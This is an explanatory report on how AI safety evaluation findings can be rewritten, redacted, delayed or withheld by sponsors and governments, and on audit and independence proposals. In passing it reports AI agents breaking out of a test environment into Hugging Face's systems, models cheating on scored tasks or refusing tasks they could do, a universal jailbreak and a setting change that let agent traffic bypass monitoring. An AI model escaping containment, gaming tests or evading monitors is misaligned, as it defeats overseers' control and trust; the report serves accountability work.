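# Protecting AI evaluation findings from editing by sponsors and governments

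## How an evaluation finding reaches the public and where it can be changed

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Others test safeguards, usually by trying to trick the model into doing what its makers trained it to refuse. Newer ones examine the model's own behavior, such as whether it deceives the people supervising it. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run many of these tests themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, complained in a 2024 keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better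 Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

Outside testing is the usual safeguard, but its findings can be changed before the public reads them. A test produces raw results, such as scores, logs and transcripts of what the model did. Ministers, customers and journalists read a *finding*, which is the evaluator's conclusion from those results, along with how confident the evaluator is and what the test could not show. Before it reaches them, the finding usually passes through people who may want it to read differently, such as a developer with a product to sell or a government that may have a policy to defend.

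### Who does the testing

A third-party evaluator is an organization that tests a developer's models but is not part of the developer. The best-known private one is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures how much AI models can do on their own. Donations fund METR. It takes no payment for evaluations, though developers give it model access and free usage (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Another, Apollo Research, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In November 2026, it agreed to place six staff inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

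Governments have evaluators too, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It published reports on models until a White House order of June 2026 stopped them.

Commissioned auditors are firms that a developer hires to examine its practices as well as its models. Anthropic, for instance, works with the consultancy Accenture. Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

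An evaluation's *sponsor* is whoever pays for it or supplies the access it depends on. When METR tests an Anthropic model by arrangement with the company, Anthropic is the evaluation's sponsor, even though METR takes no fee from it.

### Why evaluators depend on developers

Before release, a model usually exists only on computers its developer controls. An evaluator could wait for the release and buy access like any customer, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three problems with this in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The finished product's guardrails can hide what the model could do without them. Usage limits may prevent the evaluator from running enough trials for a statistically meaningful result. And if the evaluator discovers a danger, the public already has access to the model.

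METR's record shows its dependence on developers for access to models. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The three that METR produced without company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

Researchers who probe models uninvited risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues conclude that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what gets released and how people interpret it.

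### From agreement to release

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the evaluator and the developer on which model and which dangers to test, how long the evaluation will last, and what the evaluator may publish. The developer can refuse to let a question be studied, and at a government institute, ministers and senior officials can steer staff away from one. Developers' earlier pledges can also be narrowed at this stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors that November fell short of this promise.

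The developer then provides access, and its engineers and lawyers decide what that access includes. An evaluator may only be able to send the model questions and read its answers, or may also see its internal workings and the developer's own test results. The length of access matters as much. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the summer of 2026, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, went into OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups could not query the model involved.

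The evaluator controls most of the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, recommends in *Best Practice* that evaluators first decide why they are testing and define exactly what they mean to measure. They then fix a protocol (the tasks, prompts and scoring method) and run it. They also have to try to draw out the model's best performance, because a clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak. The developer can still intervene at this stage by capping queries or ending access.

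The evaluator then drafts the report. Outside pressure can influence the draft even if no outsider edits it, because the evaluator will want access again next year. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's staff wrote that the need for good working relationships had affected their judgement calls. They had sometimes held back an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. In a government institute, the writer's managers can exert the same kind of pressure.

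The next stage is *pre-publication review*, in which the sponsor or a government reads the report before release. The reviewer may also have the right to change or block the text. METR's earlier deals required company approval for certain reports, but its 2026 pilot gave companies no veto over the public report. A government institute's draft may also go to other ministries and the security services, any of which can ask for changes.

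Most people never open the full document, which later sections call the *underlying report*. They read a summary, a press release, or a paragraph in the system card, the document a developer issues alongside a new model. Because the developer writes the system card, a sponsor can change how a finding is presented at this step without editing the evaluator's text. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A press release could accurately quote the first conclusion and omit the second.

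The last stage is release, when someone decides when to publish and how much. Charnock and colleagues list four options for assessments inside a company: no disclosure, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Unfavourable findings are sometimes published. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. This example shows that a critical finding can get through every stage to publication, but we can't tell from it how many have not.

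### Five kinds of interference

*Rewriting* changes a conclusion, or its stated confidence, so that it no longer matches what the evaluator believes. *Deletion* removes a conclusion and leaves no sign that it was there. *Delay* withholds a finding until after the decision it bears on. A warning about a model's hacking ability is much less useful three months after launch than the week before, even if its wording is unchanged.

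*Selective publication* means releasing some findings and withholding others, so that the public record misleads even though each report in it is accurate. It doesn't require anyone to edit a report. METR's 2026 pilot let any company leave silently before it had approved the use of its private information, so a company that disliked how the pilot was going could have dropped out without readers knowing.

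The fifth kind is *narrowing the scope or the access* so that the finding never arises. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its AI agents. Among other flaws, METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues write that METR judged some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send the model questions would have found none of these flaws.

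This last kind is the hardest to prove, because there is no earlier draft to compare with the published one. It is also the easiest to commit innocently, because wider access takes staff time and raises the risk of leaks. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. A developer that refuses access may therefore be acting prudently or evading scrutiny. Outsiders can reasonably ask the evaluator to list what it could not examine, and Kalkar and colleagues want reports to separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess.

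### Correction, redaction and editing

A sponsor can ask for a change without interfering, because evaluators make mistakes. They may misread a log, test the wrong version or misunderstand how a safeguard works, and the developer's engineers are often the only people who can spot the error. A *correction* is a change the evaluator makes after checking the point against the evidence. A fair test is whether the evaluator would have made the same change if someone with no stake had pointed out the problem. Exchanging drafts with the developer is not suspect in itself. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, they exchanged drafts and further evidence, and the report and the review both went through several revisions.

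*Redaction* is the visible removal of specified information, such as a dangerous detail or a trade secret, without changing the conclusion. It can be justified because some of what evaluators see would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Even redaction alone can remove much of the evidence behind a finding. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions and described what was missing. This was only redaction by the definition above, because the conclusions were METR's own and readers knew about the gaps. But readers could no longer weigh that evidence themselves and had to rely more on METR's judgment.

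*Editing* here means changing a finding's conclusion, confidence or limits for some reason other than accuracy or secrecy, in a way the reader cannot see. The definition is clear in principle but harder to apply to choices of wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026. The public version described the speed-up that AI was giving the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and allowed that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR, working from one of the report's indicators, got 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Nobody altered an evaluator's finding in this case, and 1.97 is less than 2, but the two phrasings give readers different impressions of the speed-up.

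### An invented example

The following case is made up. An evaluator tests an unreleased model on ten simulated attacks against company networks and drafts this finding:

> The model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks without human help, while its predecessor completed 1. In three of the four failures, the model was still making progress when our eight-hour limit ended the run, so 6 is probably an underestimate. We have moderate confidence that the model could help an unskilled attacker break into a poorly defended company.

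According to the underlying report, four of the ten networks had active defences, and the model beat one of those four. In the same report, a rival company's model, already on sale, completed 7 of the 10. Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of such attacks, a standard calculation (the 95 per cent Wilson interval) would put the model's true success rate between about 31 and 83 per cent.

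Now the sponsor proposes a replacement for the draft paragraph. Any of these would do:

| Edited version | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| "The model completed 1 of 4 attacks on networks with active defences." | The model usually fails. The five successes on undefended networks have disappeared. |
| "Even with eight hours per attempt, the model failed 4 of 10 attacks." | The model has reached its ceiling. In the draft, the time limit was a reason to expect worse. |
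| "The model completed 6 of 10 attacks, against 7 for a model already on sale." | Release adds no danger. The jump from 1 to 6 has disappeared. |
| "With only ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as 31 per cent." | The evaluator found nothing firm. The same calculation allows 83 per cent. |

A fact-checker with the raw data would approve all four. Readers can detect the distortion only by comparing the published sentence with the evaluator's own conclusion, which outsiders rarely see.

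The sponsor could fairly argue that testing with active defences is more realistic, and the rival's score does bear on whether this release makes the world more dangerous. An honest evaluator might add either point to the finding but would not replace the finding with it.

Selective reporting can also make the model look more dangerous. A government that wanted it off the market could report only the 5 successes in 6 attacks on undefended networks, or a success rate "as high as 83 per cent", and every number would be true.

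### Why outsiders cannot settle the matter

In much of science, a rival laboratory might expose a doctored conclusion by repeating the experiment. That check is weak for AI evaluations. The evaluator may have tested an early version that never went on sale, or one with its safeguards removed. Evaluators also often keep test questions private, because a model trained on them will score higher than it should. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that exact replication may be infeasible where it would expose sensitive techniques or company secrets, and that model outputs vary from run to run.

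Even full access to the data would not always resolve a dispute over a finding. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A finding on that question depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement, so its wording carries much of the information. If readers learn that a sponsor could have changed the wording, they have no second laboratory to consult and must trust every report less, including the honest ones.

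## The case for review before publication

People who want to review a finding before publication often have good reasons. Developers argue that review catches mistakes and keeps trade secrets and dangerous details private. They also say that without it they would let evaluators see less. Security officials worry that a report can show attackers which models are useful and which safeguards fail. Supporters of joint approval, in which governments agree on a text before publication, argue that governments act on findings they have agreed to.

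"Review" can mean any of four powers. A reviewer who can only comment points out problems, and the evaluator decides what to do about them. The other three are the powers to redact specified information, to delay publication, and to veto it. A good argument for one of these powers can be a poor argument for another.

### What developers' terms allow

OpenAI's standard terms come close to granting all four. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Testers may publish research based on their work if the use is non-commercial, the text reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date and anything the tester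 created or discovered by using that model, so it covers an evaluator's own conclusions about an unreleased model. The definition also covers unreleased versions of a model, so results from a special test version may stay confidential after the ordinary version is released. One extract ends the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says no payment depends on the results.

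The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says less about publication. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices that members use or have considered, without presenting them as standards. According to the document, assessors should keep to confidentiality agreements, and developers should protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also lists independent judgment as one mark of a good assessment, but it sets no rule on who approves the assessor's report and leaves "protocols for sharing findings" to future work.

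The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has collected several developers' terms from a survey and the companies' published documents. The answers below come from an edition of its index that covered models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Company | What outside evaluators may publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
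| OpenAI | Independent tests of a released model, without approval; work done before release, only with approval |
| Google DeepMind | No publication right recorded; company staff review the evaluators' material and write the reports internally |
| xAI | Their own reports, after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own reports, without company approval, once the model is out |

These answers leave much unclear. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them what "possible redaction" meant in practice. OpenAI told the institute that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards, though it lets evaluators check its summary of their work for factual errors. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still complained that some companies revealed little about how free their evaluators were to publish.

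### Catching mistakes

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several ways a test can mislead. A task may be impossible because a file is missing. The model may have seen the answers in training, may refuse to attempt a task it could do, or may exploit a flaw in the scoring. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its first-pass result implied that the model could handle software tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After METR's staff read the transcripts and excluded successes achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

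The testing setup matters just as much. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and chances to retry. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available to the model. In a UK AISI test, raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. A developer that knows how to get the best performance from its model can tell an evaluator when a score is too low.

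That kind of correction makes the model look more dangerous, which counts in favor of the developers' argument. It would be too cynical to treat every objection from a company as an attempt to soften the result. (A high hacking score can also be good advertising, so it would be naive to assume the opposite.)

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026 shows how much an exchange with the developer can improve a report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, write that OpenAI first planned to host them on its premises for two days. They sent the company a private report that raised questions about how it had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back. After their second report noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. On that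 last visit they learned that they had misread a key word, "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the AI agents' messages. They had taken it for a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the work. If OpenAI had first seen the report on publication day, the mistake might well have been published.

This argument justifies a right to comment before publication, with enough time to use it. A developer that has found a real error can show the evaluator the evidence, and a competent evaluator will fix it. A veto makes a difference only when the evaluator has heard the objection and still disagrees. An evaluator can be stubborn and wrong, and a false alarm could seriously harm a company. But the company can publish its reply on the same day, usually to a far bigger audience than the evaluator's.

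METR has tried arrangements close to this. It sent the four companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report* one week before publication, only to notify them, then made small edits for accuracy and added some information. When METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research, it published both an original and an updated version of its review, each with an appendix explaining how the two differed.

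The argument for review before publication does not justify giving a developer a say over matters of judgement. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR estimated the length of task that the model could complete half the time at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. OpenAI could fairly have pointed to an attempt that METR had wrongly marked as cheating. Pressing METR to lead with one of the three figures would have been different, because that choice is part of the finding.

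A reviewer's comments can also change how a report reads, even if the reviewer cannot require changes. Wijk and colleagues made corrections and edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's feedback. They wrote that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their substantive claims, but readers cannot tell whether a change of emphasis came from better evidence or from tact. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation two months earlier, by contrast, METR reported that OpenAI's review had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone.

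If review catches mistakes, developers' own reports need it too. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face incident on the same day. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had drawn partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see its report before it was published.

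### Protecting secrets in return for access

A good evaluation often depends on material a company would never publish. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering), results from other tests, and details of incidents inside the company. Developers would have a strong reason to withhold such material if they could not keep it out of the published report. Review also protects against accidental disclosures, because an evaluator may not know which passing remark about a training method would help a rival.

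Evaluators largely accept this. METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property. METR also takes its own precautions. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Developers also have reason to worry about giving outside testers access to their models. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that two outside testers had found incidents in which model activity went beyond the intended limits of a test. Some cyber tests deliberately use models with weakened safeguards, so a tester's mistake can be serious. But this is a reason to demand secure test environments rather than review before publication, since reading the evaluator's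 draft afterwards would not have contained the models.

The public record gives some idea of what companies remove. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. In the Hugging Face investigation, the private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others, using curly brackets to alert readers. OpenAI also removed some numbers and part of an agent's name. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe the redactions. According to a statement on the first page, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

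All this is redaction in the proper sense, and the argument from secrecy supports it. But OpenAI's formal powers have gone further. Its communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report, and METR acknowledged that the company could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Only an informal understanding limited the review to confidentiality, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It is also hard to see why protecting trade secrets requires a communications team, whose expertise is in a company's public image, when engineers and lawyers could do the job.

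The best evidence so far suggests that developers would not grant less access if they lost the power to approve reports. The four companies in METR's 2026 pilot had no veto over the public report, yet they shared their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR wrote that the pilot gave it both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier evaluations had. If access depended on a veto, it should have fallen as editorial independence rose.

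The pilot is only one case, and the companies kept some protection. They could redact or anonymize anything non-public about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave silently, which gave them a kind of veto over being covered at all. METR had dealt with these companies for years, so a newcomer might have to accept worse terms. Still, the pilot shows that four large developers were willing to accept a right to redact in place of a right to approve.

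The threat to withhold access also works only while access is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. A company under that duty cannot fairly ask for control of the text in exchange for access.

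This argument justifies letting reviewers redact details, but not letting them alter conclusions. If an evaluator's confidence rests on a secret training method, the evaluator can state in the report that some of the evidence is private, but the conclusions should not become vaguer or more optimistic.

Review is difficult when the conclusion itself reveals the secret. For example, competitors would learn something valuable from a finding that a company's unreleased model is far ahead of its public one. Careful wording can often avoid this problem. Wijk and colleagues described the behavior of an unreleased OpenAI model, which they called a "highly-persistent internal model", without giving its technical details. If no such wording exists, it might be fair to delay publication briefly until the model's release, as long as the decision to release the model doesn't depend on the finding.

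Someone also has to check that the company describes its redactions accurately. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version of Anthropic's report, and METR reviewed the redactions as well as the argument. A second outsider, bound to secrecy, could check an evaluator's report in the same way by reading both the redacted and unredacted versions.

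### Keeping help from attackers

Security officials worry about who else will read the report. Suppose it ranks five models by how well they break into company networks. A hospital can use the ranking to decide how urgently to improve its defences, but a criminal can also use it to decide which model to buy. A description of how testers got past a safeguard is more useful to the criminal, who can copy the method. Nobody can recall the information once it is published, whereas a government that has been too cautious can publish it later.

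Government evaluators already hold some material back on these grounds. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state what they were testing for and in what context, so that readers can interpret the results. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the paper argues for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", which means withholding test material about weapons and hacking, and methods for defeating safeguards, to prevent misuse and keep test questions out of training data. Unlike selective publication, selective disclosure still releases the finding itself. Notes published by the UK AI Security Institute describe a tension between openness about methods and the risk of making dangerous capabilities easier to reproduce, and leave open what to share.

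A test of GPT-5.5 shows how the compromise can work. UK AISI's experts found a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They then built a tool that applied the pattern automatically throughout a long hacking task. In its public account of the test, OpenAI reports that the attack worked on all the malicious hacking requests it had supplied, and explains in general terms how the tool worked. It leaves out the pattern itself, so customers can learn that the safeguards failed without attackers being given the jailbreak.

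Rankings are a harder problem, because the conclusion itself is what would help an attacker. But developers publish much of this information themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported a 96 per cent success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, according to the Future of Life Institute, and compared the model's ability to exploit flaws in Firefox with that of two other Claude models. Anyone can also try a public model for the price of a subscription. An independent ranking would save a capable attacker some time, but it would also give defenders a figure that didn't come from the seller.

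Failed safeguards are a better reason for secrecy, since companies don't advertise them and a fix may take weeks. By established custom in software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. Without a deadline, a company could keep the flaw secret forever by never fixing it. The same approach would suit a model that runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can repair the safeguard for everyone at once. It suits downloadable models less well, because nobody can repair the copies people already have, so waiting achieves little. For those models, it makes more sense to publish the warning immediately and withhold the bypass method indefinitely.

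This argument therefore supports redacting attack methods and test material, and delaying publication until a fixed date. In rare cases it could support a veto. If testers found that a free, downloadable model gave real help with a particular biological weapon, even a one-sentence warning would show people where to look. It might then be right to inform only the officials and companies able to respond. They would still need the evaluator's actual conclusion, because the need for secrecy justifies limiting who receives a finding but not changing its content. A danger in one report also does not justify withholding all of them, so a general stop to publication, such as the one the White House imposed on CAISI in June 2026, needs some further reason.

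Leaving the decision to security officials alone also has a practical weakness. Outsiders can't check a claim that a detail is dangerous without seeing the detail, so they can't tell whether an official is protecting the public or hiding an embarrassing result.

### Getting governments to act

The case for joint approval comes mainly from climate science. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, line by line before release. Defenders of the procedure say this gives the summaries their influence. A government that has agreed to a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as foreign propaganda, because its officials have read the text, raised their objections and heard the scientists' answers. Delegates to treaty negotiations can then concentrate on policy, since they have already agreed on the findings.

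AI has a similar problem. A Chinese minister has little reason to trust an American government institute's report on a Chinese model, and many countries have no institute that could check it. If governments are ever to agree on limits for dangerous models, they will need some findings that all of them accept, and even an excellent report may change nothing if only the government that produced it believes it.

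This is the only one of the arguments that supports a routine veto over conclusions, and the veto it supports is a narrow one. Approval has value because it puts governments' names to a text, so each government needs the right to refuse its name, but not the right to stop scientists from publishing the underlying report under their own. The procedure also depends on including many governments with opposed interests, so that if an oil exporter tries to weaken a sentence, a low-lying island state can object. A single company approving a report on its own model, or a single government approving its own institute's work, faces no such opponent.

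Joint approval can also be too slow. IPCC assessments take years. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, between August 2025 and June 2026. A warning about GPT-5 would have been of little use if governments had needed a year to agree on it. Joint approval would suit a periodic assessment of the whole field much better than a test of one model before its release.

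Governments could also get some of the benefit by agreeing on the tests in advance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on shared ways to measure AI models. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. A government that has accepted a test before anyone knows the result will find it awkward to reject the result later, and it will have no chance to negotiate the wording.

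Companies can also commit to act on outside findings without a veto. Before OpenAI released its downloadable gpt-oss models, it asked outside assessors to examine how it had estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining them. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

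## The case for giving the evaluator the last word

Readers of a published evaluation can't tell whether the sponsor rewrote the conclusion. If the sponsor had the power to do so, readers have to allow for the possibility that it did, so the power can do damage even if nobody uses it. The remedy is to give the evaluator the last word. The evaluator alone decides what the finding is, how confidently to state it and what limits to admit, and nobody else can stop its release. Others may still comment on a draft or redact specified details.

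### How the power to edit weakens an honest report

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 100 new models have a dangerous capability and the evaluator always detects it. If the evaluator controls the report, an all-clear means that the model lacks the capability. But if sponsors can change reports and they turn half of the bad findings into all-clears, the public sees 90 all-clears, 10 of them false. A model with an all-clear then has an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous. If sponsors changed every bad finding, all 100 models would get an all-clear, and the chance would be 20 per cent, the same as before testing.

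Readers don't know how often sponsors do this and can't tell the 80 from the 10, so they doubt honest developers too. A developer that has never changed a report will struggle to prove it, but it can give up the power to change reports. Honest companies therefore have their own reason to want the evaluator to have the last word.

The argument applies mainly to good news. If a report criticizes its sponsor even though the sponsor had a veto, readers have little reason to discount the criticism. If a government wants a model off the market, however, readers have more reason to doubt bad findings than good ones. Even an all-clear that the sponsor could have edited is some evidence of safety. In the example, it lowers the estimated risk from 20 per cent to 11, although sponsors falsified half of the bad findings. How informative an editable report is depends on how often sponsors edit, which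 outsiders can rarely measure.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) come close to this argument. They write that public information rarely shows whether negative findings were "softened or withheld", and that evaluators who need access to the next model may soften their conclusions without being asked. METR reasoned similarly when it warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight, even though OpenAI's review hadn't changed the conclusions.

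### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for giving outside experts control over their own conclusions. Some of its nearly 50 authors are from METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably do some of the auditing. The paper defines an audit as outsiders using confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

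They want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate report on one model can still be wrong about the overall danger. A developer might offer its safest public model for testing while its staff use a riskier one internally. It might relax a filter the week after the test. Two components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and safeguards on a public product offer little protection if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly guarded server. A sponsor that chooses what the auditor examines can therefore get a reassuring report without editing it.

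At a minimum, auditors would be able to query the model with generous usage limits. Deeper audits would let them examine its weights and internal activity, test versions without safeguards, and retrain it. Auditors would also read incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of decisions, and interview staff. Company records of computing use would help them check for undisclosed large training runs.

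If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would infer that the missing evidence was unfavorable, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. Refusing would then hurt the company, whereas a developer can now refuse access without the public learning of it.

### From confidential evidence to a public conclusion

A contract would first set the audit's scope and each side's responsibilities. Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. That makes it harder for anyone, including the auditor, to redefine success afterwards.

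The auditors would then work on company premises or on monitored devices, and could divide the most sensitive material so that no one person saw all of it. They would record their evidence and reasoning in enough detail for a second auditor with the same access to check.

The company would see the draft at defined points. It could correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor would document these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so that readers could see the company's objections and the auditor's answers. If the two sides still disagreed, they could go to arbitration.

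The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions.

The plan by Brundage and colleagues is weakest at its last step, where the company may publish the summary itself, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An auditor could refuse to sign a misleading summary, but two fair summaries of the same evidence can leave different impressions, as in the dispute over Anthropic's research speed-up. It would be better for the auditor to write the summary and the company to propose redactions. This would protect secrets just as well.

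### The four assurance levels

An auditor who has spent three weeks querying a model knows less than one who has spent a year inside the company, and readers need to know which kind of audit they are relying on. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, though they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
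|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, mostly through queries, plus its chain of thought and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems and some of their internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in many roles | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
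| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights, and any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion |

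At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on what the company says about anything the auditor can't test. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's evaluations, so it can catch a company that reported only its best results. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company is trying hard to cheat, and is meant for uses such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping to a safety agreement.

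They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, though they hoped early investment might make both possible during 2027. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 would have been too short for AAL-2, as would the investigation at OpenAI that summer, which Charnock and colleagues put at six days on site. Apollo Research's planned four months at OpenAI would at least be long enough.

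A compulsory label stating the level would make it harder for editors to hide an evaluation's limits, which is a common distortion. In the sample AAL-1 conclusion, a three-week evaluation through ordinary queries found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. If an editor cut the words about time and access, the sentence would sound like a guarantee, but readers could still see from the label that the evaluation was limited.

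AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how hard it would be for a company to fool the auditor, not how hard it would be for the company to change what the auditor writes. A sponsor's veto would damage public trust in an AAL-4 audit just as it would in an AAL-1 audit, so the levels need to be supplemented with rules on independence.

### Evaluators' own rules on independence

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in a company they audit. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, and staff moving between auditor and developer would have to observe a cooling-off period. No single client should supply a material share of a firm's income. Other professions often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent, but AI auditors may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.

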